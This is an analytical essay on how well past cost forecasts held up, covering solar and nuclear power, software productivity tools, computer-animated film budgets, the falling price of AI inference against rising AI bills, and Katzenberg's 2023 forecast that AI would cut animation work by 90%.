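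Modellers call these figures projections and don't intend them as forecasts, though policymakers may read them that way. Way and colleagues trace part of the error to limits that modellers add by hand. Many models set a floor below which a cost can't fall, and solar costs have fallen below several of these floors. Modellers also cap how fast a technology can spread. All these limits push the projected costs up, though each may seem prudent on its own. A forecast published in 2010 that applied Wright's law without such limits came far closer to the 2020 cost. The models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

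Way and colleagues add error ranges to Wright's law, much as Farmer and Lafond did for Moore's law (Farmer worked on both papers). Way and colleagues forecast that solar power will cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world moves quickly away from fossil fuels.

Solar power seems to have become cheaper much more slowly in recent years than in the 2010s. In *Scaling Solar*, Kim, Avilés and colleagues (2026) put the fall in solar prices at about 80% over 17 years, or roughly 9% a year, which is close to the long-run rate of about 10% that Way and colleagues found. But a fall of 15% a year from 2010 to 2020 amounts to 80% on its own, so nearly all of the 17-year fall would have come before 2020. The comparison is rough, because the 15% figure is for the cost of installing a system, while Kim and colleagues compared prices of power. Prices even rose in early 2021, when polysilicon,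 the raw material of most solar cells, became scarce.

Solar modules were still slightly ahead of their trend in 2023, so any slowdown may be mostly in solar power's other costs. Even so, according to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections were still too pessimistic in late 2025, especially for solar power and batteries.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous forecast for nuclear power, by contrast, was too optimistic. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that it was not too much to expect that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders maintain that he was thinking of fusion, on which the Commission was then doing secret research, and not of the uranium reactors that utilities later built. But when a television interviewer asked him a few days later about power from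 atomic reactors, Strauss repeated the claim.

The forecast was wrong whether Strauss meant fusion or uranium fission, because no fusion plant sells electricity to the public and utilities still meter power from uranium. It is hard to score more precisely. He gave no price and no date more specific than a generation, and "too cheap to meter" need not mean free, since a utility could charge a flat monthly fee, as many towns then did for water.

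Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, so cheap fuel alone could not have made the electricity cheap. The US Congressional Budget Office compared utilities' first estimates with the final costs of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. On average, the reactors cost about three times the estimate, even after adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest. Two newer reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

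In three expert elicitations in the United States and Europe on the cost of nuclear power in 2030, industry experts' estimates were 32% higher than academics' estimates, and public-sector experts' estimates were 14% higher than academics'. Industry experts were closest to building reactors, and they may have been the most pessimistic because they knew the record of cost overruns.

### Small repeated goods and large custom projects

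A common explanation for the contrast between solar and nuclear power is that solar panels are made in factories, while reactors are built on site. A factory makes huge numbers of small, nearly identical panels, so any saving that its engineers find applies to every later panel. A reactor is a huge project, and contractors often build it to a revised design with a workforce that has never built one before. Much of what people learn on one project is lost before the next one starts.

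Small goods have an advantage partly because they spread faster. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* attributes this to lower risk and lower barriers to investment. According to Way and colleagues, solar power has grown by about 44% a year over 30 years and wind power by 23%, so solar has doubled about every two years and wind about every three and a half. If both became 20% cheaper with each doubling, solar would cost 69% less after ten years and wind 49% less.

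Growth can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 1970s nuclear power grew about as fast as solar and wind have recently, but its cost went up despite the doublings. That is what one would expect if each reactor was close to a new product.

Some energy sources don't fit the comparison neatly. Offshore wind farms are enormous and every site is different, yet their costs fell steeply in the five years after 2014. One reason seems to be that the industry began to standardize foundations and other parts, so a large project can become more like a factory product over time. Small, standard units don't guarantee a falling price either. Oil is sold by the barrel, but its price after inflation is about what it was 140 years ago, because companies have to drill in harder places as easy deposits run out.

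A film is closer to a reactor than to a solar panel, since each one has its own script, crew and design.

Experts seem to underrate the difference between more and less modular technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the formulas gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones. It may help to ask experts about a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much customisation it needed. They then used the records of past technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. In tests on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges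 overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The evidence is limited, because wide ranges overlap easily and the tests covered only three technologies, but experts had done poorly when researchers asked them for the costs directly.

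## Earlier tools that were meant to make software and films cheap

The film and software industries have adopted many earlier tools whose promoters expected them to cut costs or replace skilled workers. The cost databases omit both products and no one has kept a clean cost series for either, so the evidence comes mostly from budgets, headcounts and what insiders said at the time.

### Programming without programmers

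The first programmers wrote instructions in the code of one machine. In 1959, a committee of computer makers and US government agencies designed COBOL, a language that let programmers write statements close to English. A program called a compiler then turned these into machine code. The designers wanted managers to be able to read the programs, and companies to be able to move them to a new computer without rewriting them from scratch. Some enthusiasts expected managers to write programs too.

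High-level languages like COBOL made programmers much more productive. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, reports that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. With a fivefold gain, the same program takes 80% less time to write. If companies had wanted no more software than before, four in five programmers would have been out of work.

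Companies wanted far more software. *Enumerating full-time programmers* used the 1970 census and government wage surveys to estimate that the United States had about 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973. That was well below earlier estimates, and the article advised educators to consider whether so many programming courses were worth running. The country now has well over a million software developers. Job titles have changed, so the comparison is rough, but the occupation clearly didn't shrink.

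The next tools were meant to let people build software without programmers. In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982), the consultant James Martin argued that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so office staff would have to build many of their own applications. They would use fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes a result, such as a list of customers who owe more than $1,000, and the software works out the steps. Advocates claimed tenfold savings over COBOL.

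That was plausible for a simple report, but a larger system was harder. *EDP Analyzer* (1983), a trade newsletter, describes a team of office workers who built several small systems for their own department and then started on a new one for analyzing accounts. The coding was easy, but the system also needed data security. Because it might one day produce customers' bills, the company's auditors and its data-processing department had to examine it as well. The team didn't dispute these requirements, but they hadn't foreseen them.

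Martin was partly right. Brooks writes that by 1986 people were routinely using spreadsheets and simple database programs for many jobs that would once have required COBOL programs. Office staff took over much of the small-scale programming, and companies kept hiring programmers for the rest.

Computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, was the third big hope of the period. Its tools let designers draw diagrams of a system's data and processes, and some then generated code from the diagrams. By December 1986 there were enough of these products that the market research firm INPUT sold a report on them, *Software Productivity* (1986). Brooks doubted that diagrams would help much. He observed that programmers drew their flowcharts after writing the program, and argued that software has several overlapping structures that no single picture can show. Many companies that bought CASE tools later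 stopped using them, though some tools for designing databases survived.

Software, like film, has no standard unit, so it's hard to measure how these tools affected its cost. Lines of code don't work as a unit, because the same program takes fewer lines in a better language.

### Brooks's nine-tenths test

Brooks divided the difficulties of building software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in working out what the software must do and designing it so that the parts fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the means of expressing that design, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. In a payroll program, working out the rules for an employee who changes jobs mid-month is an essential difficulty, while a missing comma is an accidental one.

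He gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Software is complex because programmers combine repeated parts into shared ones, so the parts that remain are all different. It must also conform to arbitrary outside rules, such as tax law or another company's file format. Users keep asking for changes, and no one can draw a complete picture of a program.

Brooks's argument uses the same arithmetic as the exposed share. Removing all the accidental work can raise productivity more than tenfold only if that work takes more than nine-tenths of all effort. Brooks believed that high-level languages and faster access to computers had already removed most of it. He therefore forecast that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

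Brooks still thought that many innovations together, with a disciplined effort to spread them, should bring a tenfold improvement.

The decade covered by the forecast ended in 1996. Brooks reviewed the forecast in 1995 and judged it correct, according to Strategic Engineering's *The mythical silver bullet*. He was judging his own forecast, and he had never specified how to measure productivity. Still, a tool that let one person do the work of ten would have been hard to miss, and nobody has made a convincing case that one appeared in those years. Predictions that no dramatic breakthrough will happen are usually right, so he deserves more credit for his reasons than for being right. He went through the leading candidates, including some he liked. He was hopeful about object-oriented programming, which lets programmers build software from reusable types of component, but doubted that it saved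 nine-tenths of the work.

### Whether AI passes the test

In 1986 Brooks considered AI as a way to make software cheaper and rejected it. The leading kind was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist, and he pointed out that building one requires an expert who can explain what he or she does. He was also sceptical of "automatic programming", in which a computer writes a program from a description of the problem. People had been predicting it for almost 40 years, and he quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language". It did work for sorting data and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know which method suits which case. Brooks found it hard even to imagine extending this to ordinary software.

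The best argument that AI escapes Brooks's limit is that language models have made that extension. A model can take a loose description in plain English, choose a method, write the program, run it, and find and fix the faults. Brooks counted design and testing as part of the essential work, so a tool that does them reduces more than the accidental part. AI also helps with what he called the hardest single part, deciding precisely what to build. He thought clients can't specify a system until they have tried some versions of it, and he recommended building quick prototypes. Clients who can try five prototypes in an afternoon will find out sooner what they want.

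AI might have helped the office workers who used fourth-generation languages in 1983. Those languages had no warnings about security or audits. When someone asks a current model to plan such a system, its answer usually mentions both.

The reply is that people still have to choose among the prototypes, settle disputes between departments and take responsibility for the result. If that takes a quarter of the effort and AI doesn't shorten it, AI can bring at most a fourfold gain. So the disagreement is about whether the human share of the effort will fall below a tenth. The forecast that AI would write 90% of code doesn't answer that question, because it is about lines of code, while Brooks's test measures effort.

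### *Toy Story* and the economics of animation

Film-makers had a similar hope in 1995, when Pixar, owned mainly by Steve Jobs, finished *Toy Story*, the first feature film animated entirely by computer. Schlender (1995) reported in the *Fortune* article *Steve Jobs' Amazing Movie Adventure* that Pixar had made it with a staff of 110, about one-sixth of the usual number. Artists could store characters and sets in the computer and reuse them in sequels, toys and games. Schlender thought this "may well change the economics of animation", and Disney, which was paying for most of the film, hoped to use similar methods to employ fewer animators.

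The people making the film were more cautious. Its producer, Bonnie Arnold, told the Los Angeles Times in *I Said Draw, Pardner* (1995) that the process took fewer people but was no quicker, and the newspaper added that it was no cheaper. Ralph Eggleston, the art director, said in Snider's *The Toy Story Story* (1995) that with computers "you just trade one set of problems for another". Jobs, who owned 75% of Pixar and was about to sell shares in it to the public, predicted that computer animation might replace hand-drawn animation entirely.

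Jobs was largely right about the method, at least in Hollywood. But budgets rose, whereas Disney had hoped they would fall. Fortune (2026) puts the budget of *Toy Story 5* at $250 million. The table converts the reported budgets to 2026 dollars using US consumer prices, which have slightly more than doubled since 1995.

| Film | Year | Reported budget | In 2026 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
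| *Toy Story* | 1995 | $30 million | $65 million |
| *Toy Story 2* | 1999 | $90 million | $180 million |
| *Toy Story 3* | 2010 | $200 million | $300 million |
| *Toy Story 5* | 2026 | $250 million | $250 million |

Longer running times account for little of the rise in cost. The cost per minute rose from about $0.8 million for the first film to $2.9 million for the third, in 2026 dollars.

The crews also grew, from 129 people on the first film to 325 on the second, according to the film blog A Worthey Read. The work remained slow. *Toy Story* took more than four years, and a single realistic horse in *Toy Story 5* took more than a year, according to VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026).

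The first film's $30 million budget may be misleadingly low. People at Pixar estimated that Jobs had put nearly $50 million into the company by 1995. Much of that went into developing the tools. But even together, the two sums come to about $175 million in 2026 dollars, well under the cost of the fifth film.

Comparisons between studios need more care. Pixar's president has said that its budgets look high partly because it employs people in California and includes executive salaries and other overheads that rivals leave out. Cartoon Brew's *Pixar's President Explains Why The Studio's Films Cost So Much* adds that one Pixar film cost nearly three times as much as DreamWorks's *Ruby Gillman*. Two studios with similar technology can therefore spend very different amounts.

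Some hand-drawn animators lost their jobs to computer animation even though the films didn't get cheaper. In 2004 Disney closed its Florida animation studio and laid off 250 people as it switched to computer animation.

### Blinn's law

Computers became vastly cheaper over these years, which should have helped a studio that uses so many of them. The heaviest computing job in animation is rendering, in which a computer works out the color of every point in a frame from models of the objects, their surfaces and the lights. Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." The textbook Physically Based Rendering explains that film-makers can always imagine richer pictures than their schedule gives them time to compute, so they use faster machines to make better frames rather than to finish the same frames sooner.

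At Pixar, the time needed to render a frame rose. The journalist Chris Anderson, quoted in MasterMaq's *Rendering Frames at Pixar*, gives an average of two hours for *Toy Story* and 15 hours for *Cars* a decade later, despite 300 times as much computing power. If each machine was 300 times faster, it could have rendered a *Toy Story* frame in about 24 seconds. A frame of *Monsters University* (2013) took 29 hours, according to the film's supervising technical director in an article quoted by 512 Pixels.

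Jobs said each frame of the first film took three hours to render, Schlender gives two to five, and VFX Voice gives seven. The seven-hour figure matches the total The Spokesman-Review reports, 800,000 machine-hours for 114,240 frames, so it may include frames that Pixar rendered more than once. Even if seven is right, the time per frame roughly quadrupled by 2013.

A studio can still finish on time if it has enough machines to render many frames at once. Pixar used fewer than 300 computers for *Toy Story*, according to Looper. *How Pixar brings its animated movies to life* (Vanian, 2015) reports about 3,000 processors for *Cars* and 20,000 for *Monsters University*. An industry executive told CRN that *Elemental* (2023) took about 153,000 processor cores.

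The extra computing went into detail. Sulley, the monster, had 1.1 million hairs in 2001 and 5.5 million in 2013. The first *Toy Story* had 366 objects and the second had 1,200 models, according to Computer Graphics World's *Toy Story*. The trees in the fourth film had about six billion leaves, according to Creative Bloq's *8 mind-boggling facts about the making of Toy Story 4*. Someone has to design and animate all this, so better pictures also require more people, which may affect the budget more than the computers do.

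Enderton and Wexler argue in *The Workflow Scale* that Blinn's law cancels out modest speed-ups, but that a tool can bring a real gain if it changes how an artist works. If a picture that took all night appears in a second, for example, the artist can try things and see the result while still thinking about them. Pixar's newest renderer may be such a tool. On *Toy Story 5* it let artists see full frames almost in real time, and was up to nine times faster in interactive use. AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) reports a gain of up to four times on a benchmark sequence from the film. But the film-makers also put 50 toy astronauts and 50 toy horses into the same shots, and the first such shot crashed the software and the computers.

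Blinn's law describes how filmmakers choose to use savings, and those with less money can choose differently. The Latvian film *Flow*, made with free software for about €3.5 million, won the Academy Award for best animated feature in 2025. Cheaper tools made a low-budget animated film possible without making the expensive ones cheaper. Forecasting film budgets therefore also requires predicting how much of the savings directors will spend on better pictures.

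### Digital cameras and small budgets

Digital cameras removed the cost of buying and developing film, which is a much larger share of a small budget than of a large one. If film and developing cost $1 million on a $100 million production and $50,000 on a $150,000 one, going digital would save 1% of the first budget and a third of the second.

Very cheap films can succeed. *Obsession*, a horror film that cost less than $1 million to make, had taken $333 million worldwide by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But *The Blair Witch Project* also reached a huge audience on a tiny budget in 1999, before most directors used digital cameras, so one such hit is weak evidence of the technology's effect. Better cameras and animation tools also don't reduce some costs, such as marketing. *Toy Story 5* had a $250 million budget and needed about $100 million more for marketing, so making the film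 for nothing would have cut the total by only about 71%.

### Desktop publishing, where the cost did collapse

In the early 1980s, an office that wanted a professional-looking newsletter usually sent the text to a typesetter. Someone then pasted the printed strips onto a board with the headlines and pictures, and a printer photographed the board to make a plate. In 1985 Apple began selling a laser printer for about $7,000, and Aldus released PageMaker, a page-layout program for Apple's Macintosh computer. One person could now do the typesetting and layout and print a short run. If outside typesetting and layout had cost $50 a page, an office that spent $10,000 on the equipment would recover the money after 200 pages, and then pay for little more than paper, toner and someone's time.

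Jobs was involved in both stories. He had brought the laser printer to market at Apple, and in Snider's article he compares it to *Toy Story* because people can enjoy either without knowing anything about the technology behind it.

For a newsletter, though, the share of costs exposed to the new tools was high. The tools replaced nearly all the paid steps between the writer and the finished page, whereas a computer-animated film still needed a story, actors and animators. Few readers would have noticed improvements to a newsletter that was already neat and legible, so offices kept the saving instead of spending it on quality. A film studio that did the same would have had to release plainer films than its rivals.

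The collapse in costs was limited to typesetting. Magazines still paid their writers and editors, and postage didn't get cheaper. Typesetters lost most of their trade because the tool did their whole job. Demand for typeset pages grew enormously, but office staff produced the new pages themselves.

Brooks regarded the shift from custom software to ready-made packages as the most important long-run trend in his field. In 1960, a company that had bought a $2 million computer could justify another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, an office computer cost $50,000, and owners couldn't possibly spend five times that on software, so they bought packages instead. According to Brooks, the packages had barely changed since the 1960s, when study after study had found that companies wouldn't use them, but companies were now willing to adapt their payroll procedures to the program.

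The cost to each buyer fell because many buyers shared the expense of writing one program. Brooks reasons that a developer who sells a hundred copies is in effect a hundred times as productive. Film studios have always had this advantage, since millions of people pay to see the same film. This is one reason studios can afford to spend $250 million on making a film.

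## The price of using AI, and what companies spend on it

Computers became far cheaper between the first *Toy Story* and the fifth, and Pixar spent the savings on better pictures. The price of using AI is falling even faster than the price of computing did. Insiders forecast that fall fairly accurately, but a company's AI bill can still rise.

### The tenfold claim

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the forecast in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the price of using "a given level of AI" falls by about 90% every 12 months, and that people use much more AI as the price drops.

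Altman presented this as a trend under way and gave no end date or probability. But he also discussed what would follow if it continued, so it is fair to score it as a forecast. It includes a quantity and a rate, though "a given level of AI" must be defined before anyone can measure it.

Altman wrote, as his own example, that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold fall. Altman's figure fits only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 when human judges compared their answers but worse on a broad test of general knowledge, so whether it offers the same level of AI depends on the test. The price fell about fourfold a year if the comparison is with GPT-4o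 and about fortyfold a year if it is with GPT-4o mini, and neither rate matches tenfold a year.

### Holding ability fixed

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI dealt with this problem by tracking the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). One such score was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The researchers went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any before it. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, and the slope gave the yearly rate of decline.

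| Release | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls about 40-fold a year. The prices themselves fell about 27-fold a year from the first row to the last, with almost all of the decline before June 2024, so the estimated rate depends a good deal on the method and the dates. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

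The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their tokens can be cheap, but each answer uses many of them, so the price per token makes these models look cheaper to use than they are. Developers may also have trained some models on the test questions, which would let a small, cheap model match GPT-4's score without matching its ability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the token problem in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by calculating the cost of running the whole test, multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used. For models that offered the best value between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on the science questions and nearly 12-fold on competition mathematics. It fell almost fivefold a year on a test of software repairs, but with only 13 data points the researchers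 could not rule out a rise. Cost also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

### The newest figures

Epoch AI (2026), in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, put the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them, and in December a newer one needed about 5 million. The cost of that result fell only threefold, because the price per token nearly tripled.

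*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a larger study by Epoch AI, covering five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The study finds that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual decline was seven- to tenfold for the games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

Altman's figure is therefore within the range of the better measurements, roughly fivefold to 13-fold. That is a good result for a forecaster with a large stake in being believed, but he deserves less credit for foresight because he was mostly extending a visible trend. The venture capital firm a16z had described the falling costs in November 2024 and expected them to keep falling, though perhaps more slowly.

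The remaining disagreement matters more over longer periods. A task that costs $100 today will cost 80 cents in three years if its cost falls fivefold a year, but less than 5 cents if it falls 13-fold a year.

The cost of an ability also falls more slowly as the ability gets older. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its competitors catch up. A firm that wants AI for one unchanging task, such as sorting its email, should therefore not expect the cost of that task to keep falling at the average rate.

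### What makes AI cheaper

Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a sixth of a 13-fold fall.

Better algorithms account for more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They used families of models, each trained by one company in the same way at different sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computing adds, and credited the remaining improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold, because only three families had enough data and one gave a much higher figure than the other two.

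That estimate is about training, but customers pay for use. A model that takes less computing to train is usually smaller, and so cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computing needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. By that rule, a sixfold saving in training makes a model about 2.4 times cheaper to run. Their own estimate is that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient to run each year, which is close given how rough both numbers are.

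The researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms compete to host these models, so their prices should stay near the cost of running them. Those prices fell a little under fivefold a year on the science and mathematics tests, and about threefold after allowing for cheaper chips. On the mathematics test, prices for all models fell more than twice as fast as prices for open-weight models alone, a difference the researchers attribute partly to shrinking profit margins.

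Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, cites an estimate that running a model costs its provider about a quarter of the list price. If so, shrinking margins alone could cut prices fourfold at most, which is about six months of decline at the present rate.

### Against the fastest past technologies

Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. They seem to be comparing rates on a logarithmic scale. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops 90% in about 11 months. Genome sequencing, which became cheaper faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's list, took 2.7 years to fall that much at its average rate.

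The comparison somewhat favours AI, because it compares about three years of detailed AI data with much longer records for other technologies. Roodman and Bye have rougher evidence that the rate goes back to late 2021, but they caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Still, even the 4.7-fold yearly fall in the price of two-year-old abilities is faster than the average for genome sequencing.

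### Why the bill rises

In July 2025, Altman said OpenAI seemed about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", Fortune (2025) reported. Strauss had used the phrase "too cheap to meter" about electricity. A company's AI bill is the price per token, times the tokens used per task, times the number of tasks, so a lower price per token does not necessarily lower the bill.

The price falls more slowly for companies that keep moving to newer models. Du finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those are falls of about 47% and 36% a year, roughly the pace of transistors and memory chips, and far short of 90%. But Gundlach and colleagues find that running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark costs three to 18 times more each year. On the science questions, scores improved only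 about half as fast once the researchers held spending constant, so much of that progress came from higher spending. Spending explained much less of the progress on mathematics and software.

Longer reasoning is one cause of these costs. A model that works through a problem, checks its work and tries again produces a lot of text that the user pays for but may never read. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles.

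Agents use far more tokens. An agent is a model that works through a long job by itself, such as reading a company's code, changing it, running tests and fixing what fails. Each step uses tokens, and the agent often has to reread much of its earlier work. Arize cites Microsoft research that found coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as answering an ordinary question does. One person can also run several agents at once, because they can work unsupervised for long periods.

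### Ten times cheaper, twice the cost

Suppose the price of tokens falls tenfold in a year, from $10 per million to $1. In the first year, an employee asks a model how to fix a fault in a program, and the exchange takes 100,000 tokens. In the second year, an agent finds the fault, fixes it and tests the result, using 2 million tokens, 20 times as many.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
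| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per task | $1 | $2 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Monthly bill | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Each task costs twice as much (20 ÷ 10). If the company also gives the agent five times as many tasks, its bill rises tenfold. Altman's claim would still be true, since repeating last year's exchange would now cost 10 cents, but the company has spent that saving and more on extra work.

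The higher bill may be worth paying. For the support centre that spends $10 million a year, $200,000 of it on tokens, the token bill would rise to $400,000 if tokens became ten times cheaper but each call took 20 times as many. To break even, the centre would have to cut its other costs by $200,000, or about 2%. Most workplace experiments have found productivity gains several times that size, though a centre saves money only if it turns the time saved into lower costs.

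### What companies pay

Companies rarely publish their AI bills, but OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's earlier figures put the median at $14 a day in late March 2026 and a little over $600 by mid-August, when the typical researcher was running four agents in parallel. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, more than most software engineers earn.

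This may be a poor guide for other firms. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its models, which would be closer to $600 a day if the estimate Arize cites is right. Its researchers also have unusually good access to new models, and the company benefits if customers come to see such heavy use as normal.

Customers on subscriptions may not see how much AI they use. Arize calculates that someone who uses a $200 plan to its limit consumes about $3,500 of computing. The provider can afford this only if enough other subscribers use very little, and agents turn light users into heavy ones. At list prices the same use would cost about $14,000, or 70 times the subscription price. A company that had budgeted $200 a person could therefore go over budget very quickly if it switched to paying by the token, even if nobody changed how they work.

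High bills may in turn push prices down. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026), Phillips reports that several public indexes of token prices dropped sharply in the months before October 2026, raising doubts that demand for computing is as limitless as investors had assumed. If customers are cutting back or moving to cheaper models, some of the recent fall comes from weak demand and is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

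The philosopher Toby Ord argues that high costs of use will persist. In his view, newer models gain abilities largely by producing longer outputs, and a provider can't spread the cost of those outputs over many customers as it can with the cost of training. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular ability falls too fast for high costs to last. In its hypothetical example, an AI first becomes able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

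Epoch AI acknowledges that the fall in prices may slow. Developers get much of the saving by training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size probably also can't handle varied tasks at all.

Waiting for prices to fall works best for a company whose needs stay the same. An insurer that wants invoices sorted can wait a year and buy the same ability for less. A film studio that competes on the quality of its pictures will often want the newest model, and may pay the higher early price again each year.

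## The 2023 forecast that AI would cut animation work by 90%

The best-known forecast about AI and film-making came from Jeffrey Katzenberg, who had run two of the biggest animation studios. He chaired Walt Disney's film studio when it made *The Little Mermaid*, then co-founded DreamWorks, whose animation business made *Shrek*. He made the forecast on 9 November 2023, when someone asked him what AI would do to production during a panel at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore.

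Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes him as saying that in the good old days "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie." He added, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now."

Those three years ended on 9 November 2026. Katzenberg gave a baseline, the size of the cut and a time frame, which is more than most executives offer, and his word "literally" makes it hard to treat the number as a figure of speech. But he gave no probability, and he never said what "that" meant in "10% of that".

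### One answer, four headlines

Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years. If Katzenberg meant labour, a top animated film should now take fewer than 250 artist-years, which could be 50 artists for five years or 500 artists for six months. If he meant time, the film should take six months, whatever the size of the crew. In Cartoon Brew's headline, both fall by 90%. If the crew and the schedule each shrank that much, 50 artists would finish in six months, which is 25 artist-years, a 99% cut in labour.

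He didn't mention money in those sentences, but Bloomberg, which hosted the conference, reported them as a forecast about money in *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023). Bloomberg quotes him as saying "500 artists and years", where Cartoon Brew has five years. TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* also reported a forecast about cost. No Film School's *Former DreamWorks CEO Thinks AI Could Cut 90% of Animation Jobs* then reported one about jobs, and Futurism combined the two, with films 90% cheaper and 90% of human animators out of work.

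The jobs version assumes that studios will keep making the same number of films, which Katzenberg didn't say. If each film takes a tenth of the labour and studios make twice as many, employment falls by 80%. Studios would have to make ten times as many films as they do now to keep everyone employed.

His baseline of 2,500 artist-years is doubtful as well. At a modest $100,000 per artist per year, that much work would cost $250 million, the entire reported budget of *Toy Story 5*, including the script and voice cast. He was probably counting everyone who worked on a film as though they had all stayed for five years. If the real figure was about 1,250 artist-years, a true 90% cut would leave about 125.

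### Scoring the four readings

The forecast was far off on cost. DreamWorks reportedly spent $165 million on *How to Train Your Dragon* in 2010, or about $250 million in 2026 money. A 90% cut would bring that to about $25 million. Pixar spent $250 million on *Toy Story 5* in 2026. Disney's *Zootopia 2* (2025) reportedly cost about $150 million, and Netflix's *KPop Demon Hunters* (2025) more than $100 million.

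DreamWorks films have become much cheaper to make. *The Bad Guys 2* (2025) reportedly cost $80 million, about two thirds less than *How to Train Your Dragon* (2010) after inflation, and *Dog Man* (2025) cost about $40 million, with an outside company doing the animation. A fall of two thirds over 15 years is about 7% a year, the median rate in Farmer and Lafond's list of technologies. That rate rests on only two films, and a different pair would change it. Still, simpler styles and outsourcing can evidently save a lot, and a forecaster who credits every cheaper cartoon to AI will be counting those savings too.

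The forecast was no more accurate for the big films when read as a cut in labour or time. The realistic horse in *Toy Story 5* alone took more than twice Katzenberg's six months. The Chinese hit *Ne Zha 2* (2025) took about five years and involved about 4,000 people.

These films are an imperfect test of Katzenberg's forecast, because a film that opened in 2026 after four years of work began before he made it. A more lenient reading is that a film *started* in November 2026 will need only a tenth of the previous labour, but nobody can check that yet.

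The forecast is harder to check against jobs, because no public figure separates the work animators lost to AI from the work they lost for other reasons. Pixar, for instance, cut about 14% of its staff in 2024 as it turned from streaming series back to films. But a 90% loss would be obvious. The Animation Guild, Hollywood's animation union, represented more than 5,000 people at the start of 2024, according to CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). A 90% loss would leave about 500, and *Toy Story 3* alone had a crew of 325.

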